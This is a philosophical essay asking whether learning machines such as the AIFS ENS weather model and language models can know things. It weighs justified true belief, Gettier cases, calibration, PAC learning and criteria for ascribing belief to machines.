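# What it would mean for a learning machine to know: true belief, non-luckiness and self-assurance

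## What it means to ask whether a machine knows

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental weather service, runs a forecasting program called AIFS ENS. The program computes tomorrow's weather from regularities that a training procedure extracted from decades of past weather, whereas older programs compute it from the equations of physics. Suppose AIFS ENS forecasts rain tomorrow for a desert town, and it does rain there. The forecast was correct, but did the program know that it would rain?

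A correct forecast does not settle whether a forecasting program knows it will rain. Lang and Magnusson reported in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the first version of AIFS ENS tended to produce spurious traces of rain in arid regions, typically less than 0.1 mm in six hours. If it forecast rain for a desert town and only a few drops fell, it may have been right merely because it tends to predict traces of rain over deserts anyway. Before crediting it with knowledge, most people would want to learn how it arrived at the forecast, or at least how often such forecasts come true. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, has dealt with such questions since Plato, but almost always about people.

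### Justified true belief

The knowledge at issue is propositional: knowing *that* something is so, for instance that it will rain, or that Vienna is the capital of Austria. Knowing how to ride a bicycle, or knowing a person or a city, may be something different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), an analysis of propositional knowledge normally takes the form of a list of conditions, each necessary for knowledge and all of them together sufficient. Most discussions start from this list. A person S knows that P if and only if

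1. P is true;
2. S believes that P;
3. S has justification for believing that P.

The truth condition is there because nobody can know what is false. Eighty-four is not a prime number, so no one knows that it is, however confident they feel. Belief here means outright belief, which is stronger than thinking P rather likely and closer to having settled the question. The justification condition keeps out lucky guesses: someone who flips a coin, feels certain on no basis at all that it will land tails, and turns out to be right has a true belief and no knowledge. (Justification need not be an argument that the person has actually given. Most people would struggle to justify the belief that five plus five equals ten, and they know it all the same.)

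This is the justified true belief account, or JTB. The philosophers who spelled it out were mostly attacking it, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the history often given in textbooks, that philosophers had always accepted JTB, "a bit of a convenient fiction". Edmund Gettier, its best-known critic, argued in the three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) that a person can meet all the conditions and still not know.

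Gettier began from two assumptions that are hard to deny. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that if someone justifiably believes P, sees that P entails Q, and accepts Q for that reason, they are also justified in believing Q. In his example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. So Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket. From this he deduces, and believes, that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.

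The company is actually going to hire Smith, who also has ten coins in his pocket, though he has never counted them. What he deduced is therefore true. He believes it, and he is as justified in believing it as he is in his belief about Jones. But he does not know it, because he based his belief on the coins in Jones's pocket, and it is true because of the coins in his own.

Nearly all philosophers accept that cases like this one refute JTB as a complete definition. But decades of proposing further conditions have produced no widely accepted analysis of knowledge, and some philosophers have concluded that none exists. There is therefore no finished definition to apply to machines. Philosophers do agree fairly broadly that knowledge requires at least truth, belief, and the absence of the sort of luck Smith had.

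### Internalism and externalism

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much the knower must be aware of. Internalists about knowledge hold that at least one condition on knowing depends wholly on the thinker's own perspective, usually the condition that she has good reasons she could find by reflection. Externalists hold that no such condition is needed, and that a suitable link between the belief and the fact is enough, whether or not the thinker can tell that the link is there. Reliabilists, for example, take the link to be a process that yields mostly true beliefs. Other externalists require that the fact cause the belief, or that the thinker would not have held the belief if it had been false.

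The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes a case that Laurence BonJour devised against externalism in 1980. Norman is a clairvoyant whose power is completely reliable on certain subjects, under conditions that usually hold, but he has no evidence that he has this power or that anyone could. One day his power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. An externalist seems committed to saying that Norman knows this. BonJour thought this plainly wrong, because Norman has no reason at all for his belief.

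Externalists have their own examples, such as chicken-sexers, who sort male chicks from female ones with great accuracy and, as philosophers tell the story, have no idea how they do it. Many people would say the sexers know which chicks are male. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* quotes Fred Dretske making a similar point about animals. If a frog inherits a perfectly reliable mechanism for forming beliefs and acts on those beliefs successfully, he asked, what would it gain from a further justification for thinking the mechanism reliable? If it would gain nothing, he saw no reason to require such a justification for knowledge.

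Some philosophers take positions in between, granting that chicken-sexers know but denying that their beliefs are rational. Others, including Ernest Sosa, require both a reliable link and something on the thinker's side. The contrast still matters for machines, because a program can have an excellent record while nothing inside it represents that record, which puts it in roughly the same position as Norman or the frog. To find out whether the program knows, an externalist will examine its record, while an internalist will look for something in it that could serve as a reason.

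### What a learning machine is

A learning machine here is a program that gets its rule for turning inputs into outputs from examples instead of from a programmer. The thing to be learned is a function, a rule that assigns an output to every input. For AIFS ENS, the input is the state of the atmosphere, and the output is its state six hours later.

ECMWF trained version 2, which it put into service on 12 May 2026, first on a global reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2022 and then on its own analyses of the atmosphere from 2018 to 2024. Both are estimates of past weather, not raw observations, so a forecast counted as right during training if it agreed with a best estimate of what happened.

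ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* describes training as a loop. The program makes a small group of forecasts from the same starting point, and the procedure scores them against what followed. The score determines how to adjust the program's weights, the numbers on which its output depends. Version 1 had 229 million weights. Version 2 went through 300,000 training steps on the long reconstruction and another 7,900 on the newer analyses. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the program produces a 15-day forecast by feeding its output back in as input sixty times.

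It also produces more than one forecast. During training, ECMWF injects random noise into the program, which learns to shape the noise so that the differences between its forecasts reflect how uncertain the weather is. In use, the noise and slight changes to the starting conditions produce what ECMWF (2025) described as a collection of 51 forecasts covering the range of possible scenarios. Counting forecasts turns such a collection into a probability. *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (2026) calculated the probability of rain from ECMWF's older, physics-based collection, also of 51, as the fraction of forecasts in which rainfall exceeds a chosen threshold. If 17 of the 51 exceed it, the probability is one third.

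The spread of the forecasts is the nearest thing AIFS ENS has to an expression of doubt. The other outputs ECMWF lists are quantities such as temperature, wind, wave height and soil moisture. None of the listed outputs describes how accurate the program has been.

The same description fits language models, the programs behind chatbots. Their data are text, and the function they learn takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next piece. Researchers have asked whether these models have knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) applies five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models, and *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) starts from JTB and tests the belief condition by examining how a model's confidence changes with the evidence it is given.

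### Two kinds of probability, and calibration

It is harder to say what a correct answer is when a model outputs probabilities. If AIFS ENS gives a 30% probability of rain, neither rain nor a dry day would make the forecast wrong. The forecast can be true or false only if there is something that the 30% can match.

Jinsook Kim (2024), in *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?*, takes what a machine would know to be an objective chance. Kim distinguishes this from a subjective probability, written Π, which is the degree of belief that a particular person or machine assigns to an event. Subjective probabilities can differ between people or machines, and those held by any one of them need only cohere with each other. A true or objective probability, written *P*, depends only on the world. Kim's example is a coin with the same face on both sides. Someone who has not inspected it may reasonably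 give heads a probability of one half, but the frequency of heads in an endless run of tosses will be either 1 or 0, whatever anyone believes.

An agent that accepts a value for the true probability must adopt that value as its own probability, so the two are not wholly independent. But the agent's own probability does not constrain the true one. Descartes could give some positive probability to the evil demon he imagined, and the true probability of such a demon might still be zero. Tomorrow's rain may have no true probability at all, and Kim allows for this by adding "if any" to the phrase. If it does have one, "the true probability of rain tomorrow is 30%" is a proposition like any other, and one can ask whether a machine knows it.

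A single day's weather doesn't reveal the true probability of rain, so forecasters check long runs. Take all the days on which a machine gave rain a probability α, let *k* be the number of those days, and let *p*ₖ be the share of them on which it rained. The forecasts are well calibrated at α if *p*ₖ approaches α as *k* grows. For example, it should rain, in the long run, on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Meteorologists call this property reliability, but epistemologists use that word for the share of a method's results that are true.

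Real systems can be over-confident or under-confident. *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model* (2025) compared the forecast probability that a season's temperature would be above the lowest third of its range with how often this happened. One configuration of GenCast, another learned weather model, was over-confident, most visibly where it gave low probabilities. The probabilities from a configuration supplied with realistic ocean conditions closely matched the observed frequencies. The first version of AIFS ENS was under-confident about a range of upper-air conditions. Lang and Magnusson note that its forecasts of these conditions differed from one another by more than the typical error of their average warranted.

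Calibration is a weaker requirement than getting the true probabilities right. Suppose that in some town the wind comes off the sea on half of all days, when the true probability of rain is 60%, and off the land on the other half, when the probability is zero. A forecaster who ignores the wind and announces 30% every day will be perfectly calibrated in the long run, because it rains on 30% of days, but the forecast will never match the true probability for that day.

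### The machine's knowledge and the user's

People who ask whether a machine knows something often mean to ask whether someone who relies on the machine knows it. The two questions can have different answers. A person who reads a good thermometer knows the temperature, but nobody thinks the thermometer does. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) takes up a relevant distinction, from the philosophers Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker, between mere sources and informants. A mere source, such as a thermometer, supplies data, and its users check whether it is accurate. An informant is a speaker, and listeners also consider whether she is sincere and well placed to know. A user can gain knowledge from either.

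A machine could also know something without its user knowing it. Suppose a weather program knows that it will rain. If someone picks that program blindly out of ten, nine of them worthless, and believes its forecast, that person is about as lucky as Smith was.

*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) gives a more realistic comparison, between a clinician who consults a general-purpose language model on its own and one who uses the same model inside a larger system. The system retrieves passages from an accredited clinical guideline, keeps them visibly apart from the model's synthesis and displays conflicts between sources. The second clinician must verify and countersign each assertion before it enters the patient's record. Whatever the model knows, if anything, is the same in both cases, but the second clinician is far better placed to know which treatment is right.

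*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a gloomier view of users. It raises the concerns that fluent output gives people the experience of having an answer without the work of judging it, and that a language model is not an epistemic agent at all, so it is a mistake even to think of it as deserving trust. The first concern, if true, counts against users who skip the judging, which the countersigning clinician does not. The second is about the model and cannot by itself show that users fail to know, since people can learn the temperature from a thermometer, which is not an epistemic agent either. It does affect what sort of source the user has. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) makes the related point that a model trained on text inherits the traces of people telling one another things, but does not take responsibility for an assertion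 as a speaker would.

### Three requirements

For the machine's own knowledge, Kim states three requirements together, on the ground that to learn something is to come to know it.

To have a true belief, the machine must reach a true conclusion and hold it in a state that plays the same role in the machine that belief plays in a person.

Non-luckiness requires that the machine's belief not be true by luck. For Kim, this means that the machine must be right most of the time over endless opportunities to learn.

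Self-assurance: the machine must itself be sure, by its own probabilities, that it is right most of the time.

Kim's list has no justification condition. Non-luckiness, as Kim understands it, is an externalist condition, since it concerns how often the machine is right, whether or not the machine has access to that fact. Self-assurance is closer to internalism, though it is weaker than what internalists usually require. A. J. Ayer's version of the traditional definition, which Gettier quoted alongside his own, required the knower to be sure and to have the right to be sure. Kim's self-assurance condition requires only that the machine be sure.

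## Formal definitions of knowledge and learning in computing

Computer scientists define knowledge and learning with little reference to the debate about justification. In the oldest definition, which comes from logic, a machine knows whatever its information guarantees. In 1984 Leslie Valiant defined what it takes to learn a rule from examples, and Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) defined learning as getting better at a task.

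Jinsook Kim and Jinho Kang (2024), in *A Theory of Machine Learning*, argue that none of these definitions explains what learning is. They propose instead that a machine learns a function when it succeeds in computing it. Most of their objections concern whether the machine or its builders must know that the conditions for learning hold.

### Truth in every state the machine cannot tell apart

Jaakko Hintikka wrote the first book-length treatment of the logic of knowledge in 1962, according to *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995). In this logic, a person's information leaves open various ways the world might be, called possible worlds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, she knows a statement φ if φ is true in every world she considers possible given her current information.

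Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, adapted this to machines. They describe a system as an environment plus a number of components. Each component has a local state, which is whatever it stores or registers at the moment, and a global state consists of the state of the environment together with all the local states. Component *i* knows φ in global state *s* if φ is true in every possible global state in which *i* has the same local state as it has in *s*. In symbols,

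*s* ⊨ Kᵢφ if and only if *s′* ⊨ φ for every *s′* with ℓᵢ(*s′*) = ℓᵢ(*s*),

where *s* ⊨ φ means that φ is true in *s*, and ℓᵢ(*s*) is the local state of *i* in *s*.

Suppose a temperature sensor accurate to one degree reads 20. The possible states are all the pairs of a temperature and a reading that differ by at most one degree, and the sensor's local state is its reading. A reading of 20 occurs in states where the temperature is anywhere from 19 to 21. The sensor knows that the temperature is at least 19, because this is true in all of these states. It does not know that the temperature is exactly 20, even if that is true, because the temperature is different in most of them.

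By this definition, a thermometer knows quite a lot, though not in the ordinary sense of the word. Fagin and colleagues acknowledged this in 1986. They called the notion external because a component cannot answer questions based on such knowledge. Instead, the designer uses the notion to reason about the system.

Designers do find it useful. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 2000) treats communication between computers as a change in what the system knows, and Fagin and colleagues (1995) ascribe knowledge "even to wires". Suppose a second sensor of the same accuracy, measuring the same air, reads 21.5, so it knows that the temperature lies between 20.5 and 22.5. If both sensors send their readings to a control unit, the unit knows that the temperature lies between 20.5 and 21, which neither sensor knew.

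The definition also has odd consequences. The sensor knows that it knows the temperature to be at least 19, because it knows this in every state with that reading. This resembles Kim's self-assurance, although the sensor computes nothing about its own accuracy. The sensor also knows every theorem of arithmetic, since theorems are true in all states, so no machine could learn one. Philosophers have objected to such principles as an account of human knowledge, and Fagin and colleagues answer that the principles are uncontroversial for an external notion of knowledge. Their answer is fair, but it means the notion measures the information a machine carries, which may be far more than the machine can use.

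Kim and Kang object instead, in their Theorem 1, that the definition is circular. They take a world to be possible for an agent if it is compatible with what the agent knows. If Jane knows that Everest is the highest mountain, then no world in which Kilimanjaro is higher is possible for her in this sense, although Kilimanjaro could have been higher. To find out what Jane knows, we would have to check what is true in all the worlds possible for her, but to identify those worlds we would already have to know what she knows.

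The complaint is correct about one common way of setting up the logic. The textbook *Logic 2*, for example, explains the relevant worlds as those compatible with what the agent knows. A logic set up this way can still show how one piece of knowledge bears on another, but it cannot define knowledge.

The machine version avoids this problem because it uses the machine's local state to pick out the relevant states. An engineer can find the states that the sensor cannot distinguish from the actual one by looking up which temperatures are compatible with a reading of 20, without assuming anything about what the sensor knows.

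Kim and Kang write their proof in the notation of the machine version, but one step looks wrong. They claim that φ is true in a given state the agent cannot rule out if and only if the agent does not know that φ is false. This holds in only one direction. The sensor does not know that "the temperature is exactly 20" is false, but the statement is false in the state where the temperature is 19.5, which the sensor cannot rule out. The sensor's ignorance implies only that the statement is true in *some* state it cannot rule out. This implication follows from the definition, so it cannot show that the definition presupposes knowledge.

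To avoid the circularity, somebody has to decide which states are possible. Suppose the engineer remembers that the sensor occasionally jams and shows 20 whatever the temperature. If she adds the jammed states to her list, a reading of 20 becomes compatible with every temperature, and a sensor that reads 20 no longer knows anything about the temperature. This is true however rare the fault is, because the definition contains no probabilities. If she leaves the jammed states out, the sensor knows as much as before.

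Assumptions about how a system works can matter just as much, though less obviously. Fagin and colleagues describe two robots, Alice and Bob. Alice does not know whether it is raining in San Francisco, but she knows that either it is raining and Bob knows it, or it is dry and Bob does not know that it is dry. Alice can never be in this position if the robots never forget anything and can only observe the weather separately and then exchange messages about it. If it were dry, Bob could tell her that he did not know it was raining, and she would conclude that it was dry. But two robots with no information about the weather cannot discover it by talking to each other, so it must be raining. Since this follows from what Alice knows, she would know that it was raining, which contradicts the description of what she knows.

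Alice can be in the position that was impossible in the rain example if the statement is instead that the line between the robots is working. She sends "Hello", and Bob receives it, so he knows that the line works. Alice doesn't know that it works, but she knows that if it is down, Bob cannot tell a lost message from one she never sent.

Kim and Kang conclude that this kind of theory must in the end rely on the "knowledge" of the designers who choose the states. This is a better objection than the charge of circularity, but for the sensor to know, the designer's list only has to include every state that can really arise. She does not have to know that it does, though she needs some reason to think the list is complete before she is entitled to say that the sensor knows.

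### Probably approximately correct learning

If knowledge is truth in all the states a machine cannot rule out, then learning is ruling out states. This definition works well for sensors but badly for machines that generalize from examples. Suppose a program has to learn the evening humidity at or above which fog forms at an airfield, and it considers 1,000 thresholds, from 0.1% to 100% in steps of 0.1. In its data, the highest humidity on an evening without fog was 91.1%, and the lowest on an evening with fog was 92.4%. In the logical sense, the program knows only that the threshold is somewhere from 91.2% to 92.4%, but it has to use one of the 13 thresholds in that range.

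Under Valiant's definition, the learner may use any of the thirteen. It has to find, with high probability, a rule that is rarely wrong, but not necessarily the exact rule. Computer scientists therefore call this *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. (In an older tradition, learning in the limit, the learner only has to settle on a right answer eventually.) Let D be the probability distribution from which the examples come, *c* the true rule and *h* the rule the learner chooses. The error of *h* is the probability that *h* and *c* disagree about a new case from D. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of *h* is below ε. It must be able to do this for every positive ε and δ and every distribution D, with a reasonable amount of data and computing time.

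For a finite set H of candidate rules, a short calculation shows how many examples are enough. Call a rule bad if its error is more than ε. The probability that a bad rule agrees with one random example is less than 1 − ε, so the probability that it agrees with *m* independent examples is less than (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |H| bad rules, where |H| is the number of rules in H. The probability that even one of them fits all the examples is therefore less than |H|e^(−ε*m*). This is no more than δ as long as

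*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

Suppose the airfield will accept mistakes on 5% of evenings and a 1% risk of a misleading sample. Then ε is 0.05, δ is 0.01 and |H| is 1,000, so *m* must be at least 20 × (6.91 + 4.61), or about 230.3. After 231 evenings the program can choose any threshold that fits them all. The number of evenings needed grows slowly as candidates are added, and a million thresholds would require only 369.

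The calculation assumes that one of the candidates is exactly right. If fog also depends on the wind, there may be no such candidate, and the program can only look for the threshold with the lowest error. By a similar calculation, 2,442 evenings are enough to estimate the error of all 1,000 thresholds to within five percentage points, again with a 1% risk of failure.

Valiant's definition already excludes one kind of luck. A program that picks a threshold blindly will sometimes pick the right one, but it is not a PAC learner, because a PAC learner is judged as a procedure, not by a single result, and must do well on nearly all the samples it might have received. However, up to one sample in a hundred may be misleading, and a program that receives such a sample may give no sign of it.

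Kim and Kang object to the assumption that the examples and the new cases all come from the same distribution. They argue in their Theorem 2 that a machine can satisfy this assumption only by learning a distribution, which makes Valiant's definition of learning circular. The argument applies to the seaside town, where the true probability of rain is 60% or zero depending on the wind, and the overall frequency is 30%. To get 60% from the data, a machine must collect only the days when the probability is 60%, but they argue that it can't pick out those days unless it has already learned which ones they are.

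The difficulty is real but narrower than it appears from the theorem. If the machine has a record of the wind, it can sort the days by wind direction without using probabilities. The sorting is circular only if nothing in the data distinguishes the two kinds of day, and then it seems right to conclude that the machine can't learn the 60% from the data.

Besides, Valiant's learner does not have to learn D. D does not appear in the bound, so the same 231 evenings are enough whatever the distribution of humidity, provided that it stays the same. An externalist will add that the machine does not have to establish that the distribution stays the same, as long as it does. The fog program can rely on a stable climate without checking it, just as Dretske's frog relies on a mechanism that it has never checked.

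The externalist reply saves the definition, but it does not justify every claim that a machine has learned something. Suppose the true threshold is 92% and the program has settled on 91.2%. It is wrong only when the humidity is from 91.2% to 91.9%, which happens on 2% of evenings at the airfield. If the program is moved to a damp valley where fog follows the same rule but 40% of evenings fall in that range, it will be wrong on 40% of evenings, and nothing in the original 231 evenings could have revealed this. Real weather does not meet the assumption even at one airfield, because a humid evening makes a humid one more likely the next day. Kim and Kang are right that someone has to show that the assumption holds, but that person is whoever claims that the program has learned to predict fog, and they can show it with a few weeks of records from the valley.

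### Learning as improved performance

Mitchell defines learning without mentioning knowledge. A program learns from experience E, with respect to some class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at tasks in T, as measured by P, improves with E. By this definition, AIFS ENS has learned to forecast (T) if training on the record of past weather (E) improves the score that ECMWF gives its forecasts (P).

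Kim and Kang reply in Theorem 7 that this cannot define the learning of true probabilities, because machines with different probabilities can behave in the same way. They consider a machine that chooses the action with the greatest expected gain. Expected gain depends on both the probabilities and the gains, so a change in the gains can cancel out an error in the probabilities. Suppose the true probability of rain is 30%, and two programs must decide whether to cover some hay. One uses the true probability and the real costs. The other gives rain a probability of 60%, but counts costs in the rain at half their real value and costs in dry weather at 1.75 times their real value, so it calculates the same expected costs as the first program and makes the same decision.

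| | True probability, real costs | Wrong probability, altered costs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 30% | 60% |
| Cost if uncovered and it rains | 10 | 5 |
| Cost if uncovered and it stays dry | 0 | 0 |
| Cost if covered and it rains | 2 | 1 |
| Cost if covered and it stays dry | 2 | 3.5 |
| Expected cost of leaving it uncovered | 3 | 3 |
| Expected cost of covering it | 2 | 2 |

Both programs cover the hay, and they would make the same choice about any other action, because the factors 0.5 and 1.75 are the ratios of the true probabilities to the wrong ones (0.3/0.6 and 0.7/0.4). In general, if ν is the true probability measure and μ the wrong one, then ∫*f* dν = ∫*fh* dμ, where *f* is the gain and *h* is the ratio of ν to μ at each outcome. An observer who sees only what the programs do cannot tell which has the right probability. Kim and Kang infer that no machine can learn the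 true probability in Mitchell's sense.

The example works only because the second program has its own costs, whereas Mitchell's definition requires the experimenter to fix the performance measure beforehand. But fixing the costs is not quite enough. With the real costs, a program that gives rain a 60% chance has an expected loss of 6 if it leaves the hay uncovered and 2 if it covers it, so it still covers it. Any probability above 20% leads to the same decision.

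A better task is for the program to announce a probability and be scored by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. Announcing the true probability gives the highest expected score. If the true probability of rain is 30%, announcing 30% gives an expected score of −0.61, while announcing 60% gives −0.79. The score also reveals a fault that calibration misses. In the seaside town, the calibrated forecast of 30% every day averages −0.61, while a forecast of 60% or zero, depending on the wind, averages −0.34.

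Kim and Kang's conclusion that no machine can learn a true probability in Mitchell's sense is too strong. Their Theorem 8 shows that the equivalence disappears if a machine aims directly at estimating the true probability and its objective is the logarithm of the probability that a given model assigns to the data. They present this as a departure from measuring learning by performance, but the logarithmic score is itself a performance measure, and Mitchell's definition allows any task and any measure.

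A simpler objection to Mitchell's definition, and a more important one for the question of knowledge, is that a program can meet it without knowing the answers. A program whose accuracy rises from 10% to 20% has learned by this definition, but we would not say that it knows the answers. Even an excellent score may fall short of the best possible one, and a forecaster in the seaside town who has never thought of the wind has no reason to suspect that a score better than −0.61 is possible. Mitchell defined something close to learning *how* to do a task, and his definition works well for that and is enough for most engineers.

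### Learning in the ordinary sense

In *Learning Ex Nihilo*, Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu (2019) conclude that most of what AI researchers call learning, including deep learning, is "nothing of the sort". They hold that anyone who genuinely learns something comes to know it, and that knowledge is justified true belief. The justification must be cogent, and the knower must be able to express and survey it.

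One of their examples of the real thing is Herman, a camper who knows next to nothing about astronomy. He sees a light moving smoothly across the night sky. It is silent, moves too fast to be a high-flying jet, and blocks out the stars behind it. He rejects the idea of an alien spacecraft because the sight seems routine and the newspapers would be full of such reports. He concludes that he has seen a satellite. Herman has no large set of examples to learn from, but he can state every step of his reasoning.

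A related paper by the same two with Shreya Banerjee and John Hummel questions whether machine learning is real learning. It takes its standard from mathematics teaching, where a student who has learned a function can do more than give its values. For example, a calculus textbook may ask her to prove that 4*x* − 5 approaches 7 as *x* approaches 3. A network fitted only to examples of the function can output numbers close to 7 but cannot justify them. A function learned in Valiant's sense may even be wrong for some inputs, which a mathematics teacher would not accept.

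The argument is valid if learning requires this sort of justification, but learning in the ordinary sense does not seem to require it. Dogs learn their names and toddlers learn which cupboard has the biscuits, though neither can express a justification. Chicken-sexers learn their trade without being able to explain it. An externalist about knowledge will say that at least some of these learners also come to know something. Bringsjord and his co-authors have described a demanding kind of learning that matters in mathematics, but they have not shown that it is the only real kind.

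Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's treatment of Gettier also makes the standard less strict than it looks. In another of Gettier's cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones does not own a Ford, but by coincidence Brown is in Barcelona. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu distinguish five levels of knowledge, from "more likely than not" up to "certain", and reply that Smith does know, at the lowest level. Few philosophers will be satisfied, because the coincidence troubles them and lowering the level does not remove it. If true belief on such evidence is enough for the lowest level, a program that could state modest grounds for a true forecast would meet the same standard, provided that it had beliefs.

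The complaint about proofs is also dated. Language models learn from examples, and they can now write out a proof of a limit like the one in the calculus textbook, so they can produce something that looks like an expressible justification. It is harder to determine whether that proof is also the model's reason for its answer, because that depends on what in the model, if anything, functions as a belief in the answer.

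## What counts as a true belief in a machine

Beliefs can be false. The sensor that "knows" the temperature is at least 19 degrees is therefore a poor model of a believer, because under the logical definition it knows only what is true in every state compatible with its reading. Before we can say that a machine has a true belief, we need a state of the machine that could have been false and that plays some of the role in the machine that belief plays in a person.

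### Thermostats and lookup tables

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", ascribed beliefs to a thermostat in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). The thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree colder than the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree warmer, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. Its three possible beliefs are that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and its one goal is that the room should be OK. The beliefs can be false, since a thermostat mounted above a radiator may believe that a cold room is too hot.

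For McCarthy, it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if this gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is also useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He admitted that nobody needs beliefs to understand a simple thermostat. But when his house got too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Each hypothesis told him which part to check, and he didn't have to think about how the part measured temperature. (Both thermostats were right. A valve had stuck.)

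The philosopher John Searle thought this was ridiculous. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes his story of asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed and being told the three beliefs. But McCarthy claimed less than this story suggests. He wrote that the thermostat need not understand the concept of "too cold", and that it has no opinion about the weather or even about whether the heat is on, and no beliefs about its own beliefs.

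He also gave criteria for judging the whole set of beliefs we ascribe to a machine. The beliefs should include some obvious consequences of one another, be fairly consistent, and change sensibly as information comes in. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals, and it should believe what it asserts, unless we think it is lying. If two sets of beliefs explain the machine equally well, the smaller set is better, so we should ascribe no beliefs to a stone, whose behavior we can explain without them.

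A lookup table might store a thousand geography questions and print the stored answer when someone types one of them. Its answer about the capital of Austria can be right or wrong, but the program draws no consequences from it. If nobody entered "Is Vienna in Austria?", it can't answer that question. If Austria moved its capital and a clerk corrected that one line, every other line that mentions Vienna would stay the same. Because "it prints what is on line 14" explains everything the program does, McCarthy's preference for ascribing fewer beliefs counts in favour of ascribing none. He suggested that a program might have to ascribe "a passive form of knowledge" to books, and the table seems to be like a book in this respect.

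A language model meets more of the criteria. It answers questions that nobody wrote down in advance, takes in information from the conversation, and makes assertions. McCarthy also thought that ascribing beliefs helps most with things whose structure we know very incompletely, and we can predict almost nothing about what a language model will do by reading its billions of weights.

### From a number to a proposition

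Kim requires less than McCarthy does. When a machine computes successfully, it represents something, and Kim calls that representation the machine's "true belief" if it is true. This is only an analogue of belief, because nobody has shown that machines have minds. Kim considers the analogue legitimate because computational models of intelligence draw on an understanding of human intelligence. This reason is weak, because a model can draw on that understanding without having a part that functions as a belief. Aircraft builders learned from birds, but we would still have to examine an aircraft to find out whether any part of it functions as a feather.

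The more interesting step concerns what the belief is about. A learning machine computes a function, and a function is neither true nor false. Kim therefore turns the output into a proposition. If the machine calculates a probability of α for rain tomorrow, the proposition is that the true probability of rain tomorrow is α. The machine's belief in it is true exactly when the machine's own probability equals the true one, so

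if a machine learns the true probability *P*(*A*) of an event *A*, then Π(*A*) = *P*(*A*).

The converse does not hold, as Kim points out. The two numbers may be equal although the machine has learned nothing.

You can give an event a probability of α without believing that its true probability is α. If you know that Kim's coin has the same face on both sides, but not which face, you will give heads a probability of one half without believing that this is the true probability. With an ordinary fair coin, you would give the same number and also believe that it was the true probability. If each coin is tossed once and lands heads, you will become certain that Kim's coin will land heads again, but you will still give heads a probability of one half for the fair coin.

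We cannot tell from a single output whether a machine has a belief about a true probability, but we may be able to tell from how its outputs change with new data. This objection does not affect Kim's theorem, which requires only that the output equal the true probability, but it does matter for the claim that learning is a kind of true belief. A lookup table that stores "30%" for a town where the true probability of rain is 30% meets that requirement as well as any forecaster. Kim's belief condition therefore excludes almost nothing, so the non-luckiness and self-assurance conditions have to rule out machines that do not know.

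It may also be unclear where the probability is. AIFS ENS produces 51 forecasts, and someone outside the program counts how many of them contain rain to get a probability. A language model gives a probability for the next piece of text, but it can also write "30%" in a sentence, and the two may differ.

### Confidence relative to the alternatives

*Defining Knowledge* offers a definition of belief for language models. A model believes *p* if it gives *p* high confidence relative to the other values *p* could take. The comparison is necessary because most models give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. To test whether a model believes that Berlin is the capital of Germany, we should therefore compare the probabilities it gives to "Berlin", "Hamburg" and "Munich" at the end of the same sentence.

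By this definition, the lookup table believes everything stored in it as firmly as possible, since it assigns the alternatives zero probability. Whether a language model counts as believing something may depend on how the prompt is worded. *Defining Knowledge* gives the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". It would be odd to say that the model holds both beliefs, and just as odd to count only the correct one as its belief.

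Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed stricter conditions in 2025. They want belief attribution to rest on accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use rather than on a single verbal report, according to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026). The table below gives a natural reading of each condition and applies it to both machines.

| Condition | Natural reading | Lookup table | Language model |
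|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where the machine has had good information | Yes, if the clerk was careful | Yes, for well-known facts |
| Coherence | States about related matters fit together | Only if the clerk checked the entries against each other | Partly, since some related answers conflict |
| Uniformity | One way of reading off beliefs works for all subjects and wordings | For all subjects, but only in the stored wording | Doubtful, given Berlin and Hamburg |
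| Use | The state affects what the machine does | Yes, the stored answer is what it prints | Needs experiments |

The accuracy condition applies to the whole set of states rather than to each one, since a false belief is still a belief. If the states were wrong as often as right about matters on which the machine had good information, we would have no reason to treat them as its beliefs about those matters.

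A large, carefully built table could meet all four conditions on this reading if it stored enough wordings of each question. It would still differ from a believer in how a change to one answer affects related answers. *Defining Knowledge* describes tests in which researchers alter a language model so that it gives a different club for the footballer Lionel Messi, then check whether its answers about his league and country of residence have changed too. A table would fail this test unless someone also rewrote those entries.

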